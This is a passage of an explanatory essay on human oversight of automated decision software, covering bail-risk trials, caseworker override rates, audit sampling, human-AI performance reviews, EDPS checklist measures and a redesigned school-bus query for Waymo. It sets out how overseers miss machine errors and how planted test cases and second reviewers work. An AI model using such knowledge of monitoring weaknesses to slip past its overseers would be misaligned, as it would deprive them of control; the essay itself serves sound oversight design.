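The manager's instruction could therefore triple the share of errors corrected, from 20% to 60%, while more than doubling the number of wrong decisions. Even the best threshold would only let this caseworker reduce the final error rate from the software's 5% to about 4.6%. If better information or training raised their d′ to 3, the best threshold would reduce it to about 2.1%.

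The right threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a machine error does five times as much harm as a wrongful override, the caseworker with a d′ of 1.63 should override much more readily, correcting about 50% of errors and wrongly overturning about 5% of right outputs. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical makes sense in that office but would do harm in one where both errors are equally serious.

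Counting only the errors that overseers catch can favor an overseer who makes decisions worse. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are wrong. A caseworker who catches 60% of the errors but wrongly overturns 8.4% of right outputs doubles the error rate to about 10%. Another, who catches 40% and wrongly overturns 0.5%, lowers it to about 3.5%. The second caseworker also has a higher d′, a measure of how well someone tells right outputs from wrong ones (about 2.3, compared with 1.6 for the first).

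The exact figures in the table depend on the assumption that suspicions form two bell curves, which may not hold in practice. The software's worst errors may be the ones that look most plausible, in which case the overseer will miss them at almost any threshold. A manager who plans to change how readily staff override the software should therefore try the change on a small group and measure both rates.

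### Sampling acceptances as well as overrides

To estimate the rates, reviewers have to establish the right answers for a sample of real decisions. An organisation can also plant test cases with known answers. Many organisations are initially inclined to review the overrides, because somebody disagreed in those cases.

If the decision is yes or no and both kinds of error are equally harmful, oversight lowers the error rate whenever more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example, only 200 of the caseworker's 485 overrides, or 41%, were right. Those 200 corrections could be all the errors the software made or only a tenth of them, so reviewers also have to check the decisions the overseer accepted to find out how many errors the overseer missed.

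Acceptances also far outnumber overrides in some systems. In Catalonia, prison staff use software called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend, and they either confirm its assessment or change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only 18% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. A review of only the overrides would miss nearly 97% of these decisions. The high agreement rate does not prove that staff check carelessly, because most of the assessments they accept may be correct low-risk ones. Reviewers would need to know how often staff agreed with each kind of assessment, then check a sample of each.

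The sample has to be large because wrongful overrides are rare. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, reviewers need about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*² cases. For a wrongful override rate near 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005², or about 1,520 adequate outputs. A sample of 100 would be almost useless because it would contain one wrongful override on average and often none.

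If the machine error rate is 5%, a random sample of 1,600 decisions should contain about 1,520 adequate outputs and 80 errors. If the overseer corrects about 40% of those errors, the sample is large enough to estimate that rate only to within about 11 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points would take about 370 errors, which requires reviewing about 7,400 decisions.

If the records show which decisions were overrides, reviewers can do better by checking all the overrides and a random sample of acceptances. In the first example, they would check all 485 overrides and perhaps 1,000 of the 9,515 acceptances. If 32 of the 1,000 are wrong, probably about 300 of all the acceptances are wrong. The software therefore made about 500 errors, of which the caseworker corrected 200, or 40%. The true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half. Reviewers have to scale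 up the results from the acceptance sample before combining the two groups, because overrides are heavily overrepresented in the 1,485 files they read.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter more as the software improves. Suppose the software is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, and reviewers wrongly fault 1% of its right outputs. They will report about 199 errors, but 99 of these will be the reviewers' own mistakes. Most of those 99 will look like errors that the overseer missed, so the overseer will seem much worse than they are. Fewer of these mistakes will remain if two people review each case separately and a third settles disagreements. The reviewers should not know what the software or the overseer decided, or how the case turned out.

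### Outcomes that nobody sees

For many decisions, as with refused loans, reviewers cannot establish the right answer from the file. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a loan officer overrides the software to approve an applicant who then defaults, the bank can see that the override turned out badly, but if the officer overrides it to refuse someone who would have repaid, the bank never finds out. An analysis of observed outcomes alone will therefore make overseers who refuse too many people look better than they are.

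A randomised trial can get around part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that Kosuke Imai and others had begun. A judge decided whether to release arrested people on a promise to return to court or to require a cash deposit first. Software called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended one or the other, and the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

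Made-up figures show how the method works. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each half.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 555 |
| Released, then arrested again | 140 | 125 |
| Cash bail, would have had no new arrest | Unknown | Unknown |

Because the cases were split at random, the two halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge correctly released five fewer of them with the software, the judge must have required cash from five more of them. So the software led to five more unnecessary demands for cash and 15 fewer releases followed by an arrest, or ten fewer errors overall. Nobody knows how many people in either half faced unnecessary cash bail, but the difference between the halves is enough to tell whether the software reduced errors.

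Among 1,891 first arrests in the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the judge saw the software's recommendation. They also found no evidence that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it in the right cases. The recommendations did influence the judge somewhat, since the judge departed from them in about 30% of cases without seeing them and about 25% after seeing them. The data were interim, covering around 40% of the people enrolled, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

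The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for its error rate. The limits were tight enough to show that the software would have made more unnecessary demands for cash than the judge did. The data clearly favoured the judge if an unnecessary demand for cash was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data favoured neither. The threshold depended on what the court wanted to prevent. In an earlier version of the analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) put it at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent offences.

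This seems to contradict Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that about 90% of bail judges did worse than the software, but they compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. In Dane County, the software was harsher than the judge, and a harsher decision-maker will usually make more unnecessary demands for cash, however well it ranks people by risk. The Dane County trial also involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

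A second trial, in Utah, had the opposite pattern. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The judges were much harsher than the PSA. When they did not see its recommendation, they required cash bail where the PSA recommended release in 52.7% of all cases, and released people where it recommended against release in only 5%. When they saw the recommendation, the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

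Whether that was an improvement depended on how bad the researchers assumed each result was. When they assumed that cash bail was more harmful in itself, judges did better with the software under a wider range of conditions. Under other assumptions, the software's advantage became uncertain. A court therefore has to decide how bad an unnecessary demand for cash is before it can use an experiment to judge whether the software helps.

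Imai and colleagues also question what should count as a right answer. The Dane County analysis treated cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again if released without it. But some of those people would have been arrested again even with cash bail, so requiring it achieved nothing. For others, bail might have prevented the arrest, and for a few it might have caused one, for instance by making them lose a job. Distinguishing these groups requires estimating what would have happened under each decision. The researchers could attempt this in Utah because they had the files the judges used and could compare similar files on which judges decided differently. Their estimates would be wrong if the judges had relied on something outside those files.

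### Overseers who carry habits from case to case

Randomised trials of this kind usually assume that an overseer treats each case separately. A judge who sees a recommendation in one case is supposed to decide the next case, without one, exactly as if the software did not exist. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people do not work this way, and they model three habits that could distort the results:

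- **Exposure.** A judge who sees recommendations often may build them into a routine, while one who sees them only occasionally may ignore them.
- **Limited capacity.** A judge who sees many "high risk" warnings may run out of time or willingness to act on them.
- **Lost trust.** A judge who learns that some recommendations were wrong may pay less attention to later ones.

The first habit makes a trial underestimate the software's influence. Suppose the software recommends cash bail for an extra 10% of defendants, beyond those a judge would choose alone. A judge new to the software would follow 20% of these extra recommendations, and this share rises steadily as the judge sees recommendations in more cases, reaching 60% when every case has one. In a trial that shows recommendations in half the cases, the judge follows 40% of the extra ones, so the trial finds that the software increases cash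 bail by 4 percentage points. If the court then adopts the software for every case, the increase is 6 points. The second habit makes a trial overestimate the software's influence, because judges see fewer warnings in the trial than they would after full adoption and so respond to a larger share of them.

Raji and Liu propose assigning the software to judges instead of cases, so that some judges always see its recommendations and others never do. This was impossible in the Dane County trial because a single judge handled all the cases and saw the recommendation only when the case number was even. The trial's researchers tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no significant effect. But Raji and Liu point out that the test, which shuffled the order of the cases, cannot detect a habit that depends on how often the judge sees recommendations overall.

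Raji and Liu demonstrated the problem with equations and simulated judges, so their work does not establish how strong these habits are in real courts. A trial that assigns the software by person also needs many judges, because with only one in each group, any difference might come from the judges themselves. The trial's precision depends largely on the number of judges, and thousands more cases will not make up for having only four. An organisation with a small team may have to assign the software by case instead and treat the result as evidence about partial use.

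### Joint performance in experiments

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with software, but most of them do not measure whether the person improves on the software's decisions, because they compare a person using software with a person working alone. If a doctor gets 70% of diagnoses right alone and 80% with software, the software has helped the doctor. But if the software alone gets 85% right, the doctor's involvement has made the decisions worse.

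*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the software alone and both together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For tasks of choosing between set options, which are closest to the decisions discussed here, the loss was slightly larger, at 0.27.

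The result depended most on whether the person or the software was better alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the software when the software was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, so these results come mostly from people acting as overseers. Showing people the software's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

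One set of experiments in the review used the same design, and software of the same accuracy, for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

With the hotel reviews, the software was wrong 27% of the time and the final answers were wrong 31% of the time. By the formula, people must have spoiled at least 5.5% of the software's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. With the birds, the final error rate was only 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the software's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who barely do better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding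 which of the software's answers to reject.

Those experiments mostly predate modern language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same general pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 after the researchers removed outliers). Only 54 experiments made the second comparison, while 451 made the first, so most of this research still cannot show whether a person improves on the AI.

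The 2026 review weakens the 2024 review's finding that, when a person alone was better than the AI alone, a combination of the two clearly beat both. In such experiments, the 2026 review found that combinations did not beat people by a wide margin. It also found larger improvements over people alone when the AI gave an explanation, whereas the 2024 review had found no significant effect. However, the experiments varied greatly, and these comparisons between different kinds of experiment cannot establish what caused the differences. For the 2026 review, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they warn that errors may remain.

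*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested more directly what happens when people can change the software's output. In this Swiss experiment, 292 people, mostly students, predicted how well American teenagers had done in a maths test. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, and others could adjust it first.

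Participants who had to submit the model's estimates unchanged chose to use the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust the estimates chose it 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Oversight could have helped most where the model's errors were largest, but participants adjusted those estimates less often, and by smaller amounts, than estimates with smaller errors.

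The participants had no special expertise, saw only the facts the model had already used, and never learned whether their predictions were right. Few organisations would choose to set up oversight this way, although some give their overseers little more to work with. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between greater use and lower accuracy will probably depend on how reliable the software is, how expert the overseer is, and whether the overseer can understand the information behind the output.

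Overseers who make software less accurate can still reduce errors overall if their presence leads more offices to adopt it. Suppose officials working alone are wrong in 10% of cases, software alone in 5%, and software with an overseer in 5.85%. If half of all offices would adopt the software without an overseer and 90% would adopt it with one, the average error rate across all offices is 7.5% without overseers and about 6.3% with them. This benefit depends on some offices otherwise refusing the software, so once all of them have adopted it, the overseers only add errors.

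### When combinations win

A person can improve on the software's decisions even if they are less accurate than it overall. Suppose the software has a 5% error rate, and an official working alone would get only 80% of claims right. But for one claim in ten, the official has a document that the software never saw and that settles the claim. If the official overrides the software only when such a document contradicts it, they will correct about a tenth of its errors and introduce no new ones, so the error rate will fall to about 4.5%. The call workers in Allegheny County had this kind of advantage over the risk score.

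The official loses this advantage if they also override outputs on instinct. If they wrongly overturn even 1% of the correct outputs, they add 95 errors per 10,000 claims and remove only 50. Combinations therefore do best when the overseer has information the software lacks and overrides only on that basis, or when the overseer is much better at the task, as people were with the birds.

Dividing a task between a person and software may work better than having both do all of it. In most of the decision experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the software made a complete decision and a person then made it again. Only three experiments gave each a separate part of the task in advance. On average, the combinations in those three slightly outperformed the better of the person or the software alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments the gain could easily have been chance. In their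 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work is the most promising lead in this research, but too few controlled experiments have tested it to show how large the benefit is.

Organisations can also show the overseer the software's output only in certain cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to look for the best rule for choosing those cases. The rule they found would have shown the judge a recommendation only for people who scored high on all the software's measures of risk, and left the judge to decide the vast majority of cases alone. It would have lowered the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

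## Designing oversight that guards against both errors

An organisation planning oversight has to decide whether a person should look at every case, what that person should do, and what would help them do it well. Reducing one kind of overseer error can increase the other, so the organisation should first find out which its overseers make more often and which does more harm.

### Whether a person should decide each case

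The case for a human decision-maker is strongest where a decision depends on values as well as facts. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi use the example of criminal sentencing. Whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long they should spend in prison depends partly on what punishment is for. Software can estimate the chance that they will reoffend, but it can't determine how much that chance should affect the sentence. Solove and Matsumi also describe a university that wants to treat applicants consistently, make exceptions for unusual talent and admit a varied class. An admissions officer can balance these conflicting aims in ways that are hard to write down beforehand.

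People can also respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw. A caseworker who meets an amputee can see that "no foot problems" is misleading, even if the form has no better option. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. An official who listens and can make an exception respects their dignity in a way that a more accurate score does not.

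The opposing case is based on how badly people often decide. According to Solove and Matsumi, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms avoid mental shortcuts and remove "noise", the unwanted variation that leads two officials to treat the same case differently. Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor add that machine learning often predicts more accurately than people. The bail research partly supports them, since most judges chose less accurately than the software at the same release rate. An eligible claimant loses the same rent money whether a person or a program refuses her, so paying her correctly and promptly is also a way of respecting her.

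Solove and Matsumi reply that consistency can make bias worse, because biased software can harm everyone it disfavours, while a biased official harms only the people whose cases they handle. But consistent bias is also easier to find and repair. The developer of the hospital software in Obermeyer's study removed most of the bias with one new version, and no one can correct the biases of thousands of doctors that way. A better objection to full automation is that accuracy measures only how well the software predicts a particular outcome. A tool could predict reoffending perfectly and still leave out most of what a judge has to consider when sentencing.

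Each side is therefore right about some decisions. Checking whether an income is below a fixed limit takes little judgement, and a person who repeats the check on every file will mostly add delay and a few mistakes. But deciding whether a missed appointment deserves four weeks without income takes a good deal of judgement.

Organisations can also review only some decisions. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists checks on selected outputs and reviews that begin only when an affected person asks for one. Reviews on request cost the organisation little, and the person asking may supply a fact that the software lacked. Green objects that they put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know that they can ask. An organisation that relies on such reviews should also check a random sample of the cases nobody contests.

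### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests people cannot do so reliably. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

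His more original argument is that such rules make flawed tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it may not change any sentence, and that letting it change sentences raises the concerns that worried the court. The warnings may not help much either. Solove and Matsumi report that Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača gave them to participants in an experiment and found no significant effect on their decisions.

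Having an overseer can also draw attention away from whoever chose the tool. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators did poor work, but considers the people who bought and sold such a system more responsible.

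He proposes that a government agency should have to justify a tool before using it. The agency would first rule out uses that are unjust no matter how accurate the tool is. For other uses, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A tool is trustworthy if the agency has tested its accuracy and fairness on this task and outsiders can inspect it.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
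|---|---|---|
| **Tool is not trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Tool is trustworthy** | The tool makes most or all decisions | People decide, with help from the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the tool, the agency tests the two together in a laboratory, first with members of the public because that is quick and cheap, then with the staff who would do the job. It also plans how to monitor the staff and the tool afterwards. The agency then publishes its case, and cannot use the tool until the public or an elected body approves. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

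One objection is that Green is too pessimistic about overseers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point to operators who did find machines' errors and to growing knowledge of what helps them. Green acknowledges one such example, the Allegheny County call workers. But he asks for evidence in each setting, so a good result in one county is a reason to run his test elsewhere.

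The proposal also has a drawback that he says little about. When the evidence is missing, people normally go on deciding alone. If officials alone get 10% of 10,000 yearly claims wrong, and software with an overseer would get 5.85% wrong, each year of waiting for proof means 415 more wrong decisions. A limited trial would reduce that number. Institutions can also fail in the same way as overseers. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet left out the averaging, so publishing it would have helped only if the agency had included the actual calculation.

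Green's requirement to test people and software together before adoption is still sound despite these objections, and a company can follow it as easily as a government agency can. His requirement of public approval is harder to apply to a company, which usually has no elected body to give it.

### Three roles for the overseer

If an organisation does involve a person, it has to choose how much the result will depend on them. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, analyse this choice using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. If the overseer must tick a box to confirm that they have read a summary, but the program then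 does the same thing regardless, the box is not a real question.

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three setups by the number of real questions, and illustrate them with a driver who uses a route planner.

| Setup | What the driver does | Failures it invites |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop-or-proceed monitoring** (no real questions) | Accepts or rejects a single route | Fatigue, automation bias, fear of stopping the process |
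| **One decision at the end** (one real question, whose answer is the result) | Picks one of several routes | A confusing or incomplete display, too little time, a biased judgement that nobody checks |
| **Repeated exchange** (several real questions) | Settles times, stops and priorities as the planner works | Tiredness, small biases that add up, unclear roles, many questions that barely affect the result |

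They use a fatal crash in March 2018 to show how monitoring fails. An Uber employee sat at the wheel of a self-driving test car, instructed to keep her hands just off the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the car hit and killed the pedestrian. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, but a warning that late would have left almost any driver without time to react.

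Chiodo and colleagues prefer repeated exchange between the person and the software where possible. The person learns something about what the software is doing from each question, and can supply facts and values along the way. Questions also break a large choice into manageable parts. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ options, or more than a million, which is too many for anyone to choose from in a list.

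But their preference rests mainly on theory and case studies, and each added question gives the overseer another chance to answer wrongly. If an overseer answers each question correctly 98% of the time, and a decision depends on five independent answers, all five will be right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Repeated exchange suits an overseer who knows things the software doesn't much more than it suits a tired employee with no extra information.

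An overseer must be able to decide a case themselves to correct a wrong refusal of benefits, but they only have to notice that something is wrong to stop it. A benefits office can therefore let overseers send doubtful refusals to a specialist without proposing a decision of their own. This reduces the risk that an overseer who rightly rejects an output will replace it with another mistake.

### Conditions for effective oversight

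An overseer may be unable to perform even a well-chosen role. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

The overseer must know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what each intervention would do. This knowledge does not have to be perfect, only sufficient for the task.

Overseers also need the power to affect outcomes. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. Overseers lack this power if the stop button is broken or managers always ignore their objections.

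Self-control means that the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job itself prevents self-control, and telling the overseer to concentrate will not help.

Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. An employer can weaken these intentions by paying for speed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

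Understanding, power and self-control are roughly the conditions philosophers set for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise an overseer's effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation cannot count an overseer as a safeguard if that person could not have known about an error or stopped it. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, suggests that people notice when they lack real power. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to the drone's crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

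A designer can use the conditions to find what is missing, but not to predict an error rate. Each condition is a matter of degree, and a well-informed, attentive and willing overseer will still make some mistakes. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness as reducing risk, so a designer applying their conditions has to count wrongful overrides among the risks. Otherwise an overseer who stops every doubtful payment could look effective while many honest claimants go unpaid.

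### Measures and the errors they affect

In May 2026 the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment list for EU institutions that includes several of the measures below. The checklist reports no trials of these measures, and the evidence elsewhere is uneven.

| Measure | Error it mainly reduces | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
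| A first judgement before seeing the output | Wrongful acceptance | Wrongful overrides by people who cling to their first answer |
| Referral of uncertain cases only | Wrongful overrides | Confident machine errors that nobody reviews |
| Hidden test cases | Wrongful acceptance | Wrongful overrides by people who come to expect errors |
| Time and caseload limits | Both, if there is evidence to check | Cost and delay |
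| Reasons or approval for overrides | Wrongful overrides | Wrongful acceptance |
| Logs of what the overseer saw | Neither directly, but both become measurable | Wrongful acceptance, if only overrides attract scrutiny |

Overseers cannot simply copy a system's output if they must record their own answer before seeing it. Green cites experiments, including one of his own with Yiling Chen, in which prompting people to answer first improved the decisions they made with an algorithm. But in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, some doctors gave up right answers for wrong ones after seeing the language model's answer, even though all of them had answered first. The study had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it cannot show how much the order mattered. Answering first requires a full human assessment of each case, so a large office might reserve it for its most serious decisions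 and a random sample of the rest.

**Referral of uncertain cases.** In the earlier example, a caseworker who corrected 40% of errors and wrongly overturned 3% of correct outputs raised the number of errors in 10,000 claims from 500 to 585. Now suppose the software refers only the 2,000 claims where its confidence is lowest, and that these contain 300 of the errors. At the same rates, the caseworker corrects 120 errors and adds 51, so the total falls to 431. The total is lower because the caseworker no longer overturns correct outputs among the other 8,000 claims, where errors are rare. The 200 errors in those claims take effect without review, so someone still has to check a sample of the high-confidence decisions.

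Having a person decide the cases the software is unsure about depends on the software being less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction that gives a partial guarantee. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Researchers found that, on certain tasks, people chose more accurately when they could pick only from this set. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the software can be wrong more than 5% of the time when it decides alone. If 800 of 1,000 cases produce a single answer, and all 50 sets that lack the right answer are among them, the software will be wrong in 6.25% of those 800. A person who can pick only from the set also cannot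 choose the right answer when the set lacks it.

**Hidden test cases.** Overseers miss more errors when errors are rare, so an organisation can plant some to make them more common. If 1,000 files contain ten machine errors, adding 40 planted ones raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to nearly 5%. The organisation can also use the planted files to measure the overseer's accuracy, because it knows the right answers. The EDPS asks for regular "anomaly injections" where these would harm neither the overseer's performance nor the people affected, so no planted decision may reach a real claimant. The test files should also include correct outputs that look unusual. If every planted file is wrong, overseers can score perfectly by rejecting anything unusual, and they may carry the habit into real cases.

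**Time and caseload limits.** The EDPS asks organisations to set a maximum workload for each shift, keep overseers free of other tasks while they review, and give them breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. An office can calculate the maximum from the time a proper check takes. If each check takes 12 minutes, an eight-hour shift has room for at most 40 checks, and fewer with breaks. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline answers or on areas where the AI was weak. This was a design workshop with four groups of three, so it is better evidence of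 how people experience such work than of how many errors they catch.

**Reasons and second checks.** An overseer who must name the fact behind an override is less likely to act on a hunch, but the extra work discourages good overrides too. Solove and Matsumi expect that people who depart from an algorithm will face suspicion and need a lot of courage, and the Polish job centre staff described something similar. Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. An office can make the extra work less one-sided by keeping the form short and also asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances.

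With a second reviewer, the result depends heavily on how the two answers are combined. Suppose two caseworkers separately review all 10,000 claims at the rates used above, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker decides | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| Either of two can override | 64% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Both must agree to override | 16% | 0.09% | 4.3% |

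When both errors are equally harmful, requiring both caseworkers to agree to an override gives the best result in the table, but it leaves 84% of the machine errors uncorrected. If a wrongful refusal can make someone homeless, letting either caseworker override it may be worth the extra mistakes. Two people who read the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake, so the second check will change less than it does in the table. The EDPS wants more than one person to review high-stakes decisions independently. It also asks for a written procedure for settling disagreements, including those between a person and a system that reports high confidence. A procedure that always favoured the confident system would remove the protection of human review in the cases that most need it.

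Logs should preserve the screens, time stamps and answers that a later investigator will need. The EDPS asks organisations to record and analyse all overrides and to audit a sample of decisions, such as 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. If overseers know that someone will examine every override but only a tenth of the other decisions, accepting the machine's decision is safer for them. Managers should use the logs first to find faults in the process, and should examine wrong acceptances as seriously as wrong overrides.

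### Repairing the machine first

None of these measures is a good way to handle a machine error the organisation already knows about. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a faulty design and should not be deployed until its developers have dealt with the risks. Green agrees, and adds that an agency should stop using a tool it cannot repair.

Suppose a single fault causes 300 of the software's 500 errors. If a caseworker corrects 40% of those 300, 180 people are still left with a wrong decision. Successfully repairing the fault would prevent all 300 errors without overturning any correct outputs. It would also lower the break-even rate of wrongful overrides, which is one reason to reassess the oversight after every update, as the EDPS asks.

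Someone also has to check that the repair worked, as NHTSA is now doing with Waymo's school bus software. Until then, overseers need the power to stop the whole system if they suspect a fault that affects many cases. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says those who use it must not face reprisals. It also asks organisations to investigate the causes of a failure without looking for a scapegoat, give affected people an easy way to appeal, rotate staff between tasks, and regularly test how well staff decide without the software. Such tests would reveal the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about.

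The EDPS wants overseers to receive plain-language explanations and confidence scores. This item on the list is more doubtful, because explanations have sometimes made wrong advice more convincing. An organisation should test them on its own overseers, with both right and wrong outputs, before relying on them.

### Counting the risks of intervention

Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and their framework includes the risks that oversight itself adds. In the least demanding form of oversight, a person takes over when the system fails. It is harder to detect wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding aim is for people to step in when outputs are wrong and leave right ones alone, so that oversight reduces both the system's risks and those that human intervention introduces.

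The framework divides oversight among several layers. One person may correct a single output as it appears, while developers look for patterns across many cases and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Because discrimination is rarely visible in a single case, the person correcting individual outputs needs a way to report suspicions to someone who sees many cases.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for each layer, in which the organisation writes down what the overseer should notice, when and how they may intervene, and what harm a wrong intervention or a failure to act could do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other, which is another reason not to assume that a second reviewer doubles the protection. The exercise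 showed that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but it did not measure whether overseers then made fewer errors.

### Redesigning the school bus question

The following example redesigns the question that Waymo's software sent to its agent in January 2026. Waymo has not announced such a design, and nobody has tested it.

The safe default is for the car to stay stopped. If its cameras clearly show a school bus with its signals on, the software doesn't need human input, and the car waits until the lights go off and the stop arms fold in. If the software can't tell, it sends a question, and the car stays stopped unless it receives a clear answer. It also stays stopped if the connection is lost or the reply is late.

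The agent answers two questions instead of one: "Is the stopped vehicle a school bus?" and "Is any red light flashing or any stop arm out?" Each has buttons for "Yes", "No" and "Can't tell". The wording describes what the agent can see, so they do not have to work out what counts as an "active signal". Choosing "Can't tell" keeps the car stopped. The screen shows the time of the latest image, so the agent can tell if the picture has frozen, and the system saves a copy of everything the agent saw.

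If the agent's answer would let the car go but the car's own detection still indicates a bus with its signals on, the software sends the same questions to a second agent, who gets a fresh view and does not see the first agent's answers. The car moves only if both agents say it may. The software sometimes sends routine questions to second agents too, so that they cannot infer a disagreement from being asked.

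Suppose each agent is wrong 2% of the time in either direction, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 disputed cases where the signals really are on, a single agent would wrongly release the car 200 times, and two agents would do so four times. In 10,000 disputed cases where the signals are off, needless waits would rise from 200 to 396. The design prevents 196 illegal passes in the first group but adds 196 needless waits in the second, which is worthwhile when children may be crossing. A long wait can still block traffic or tempt other drivers into a dangerous manoeuvre, so after a set time a supervisor should look for a route that does not pass the bus.

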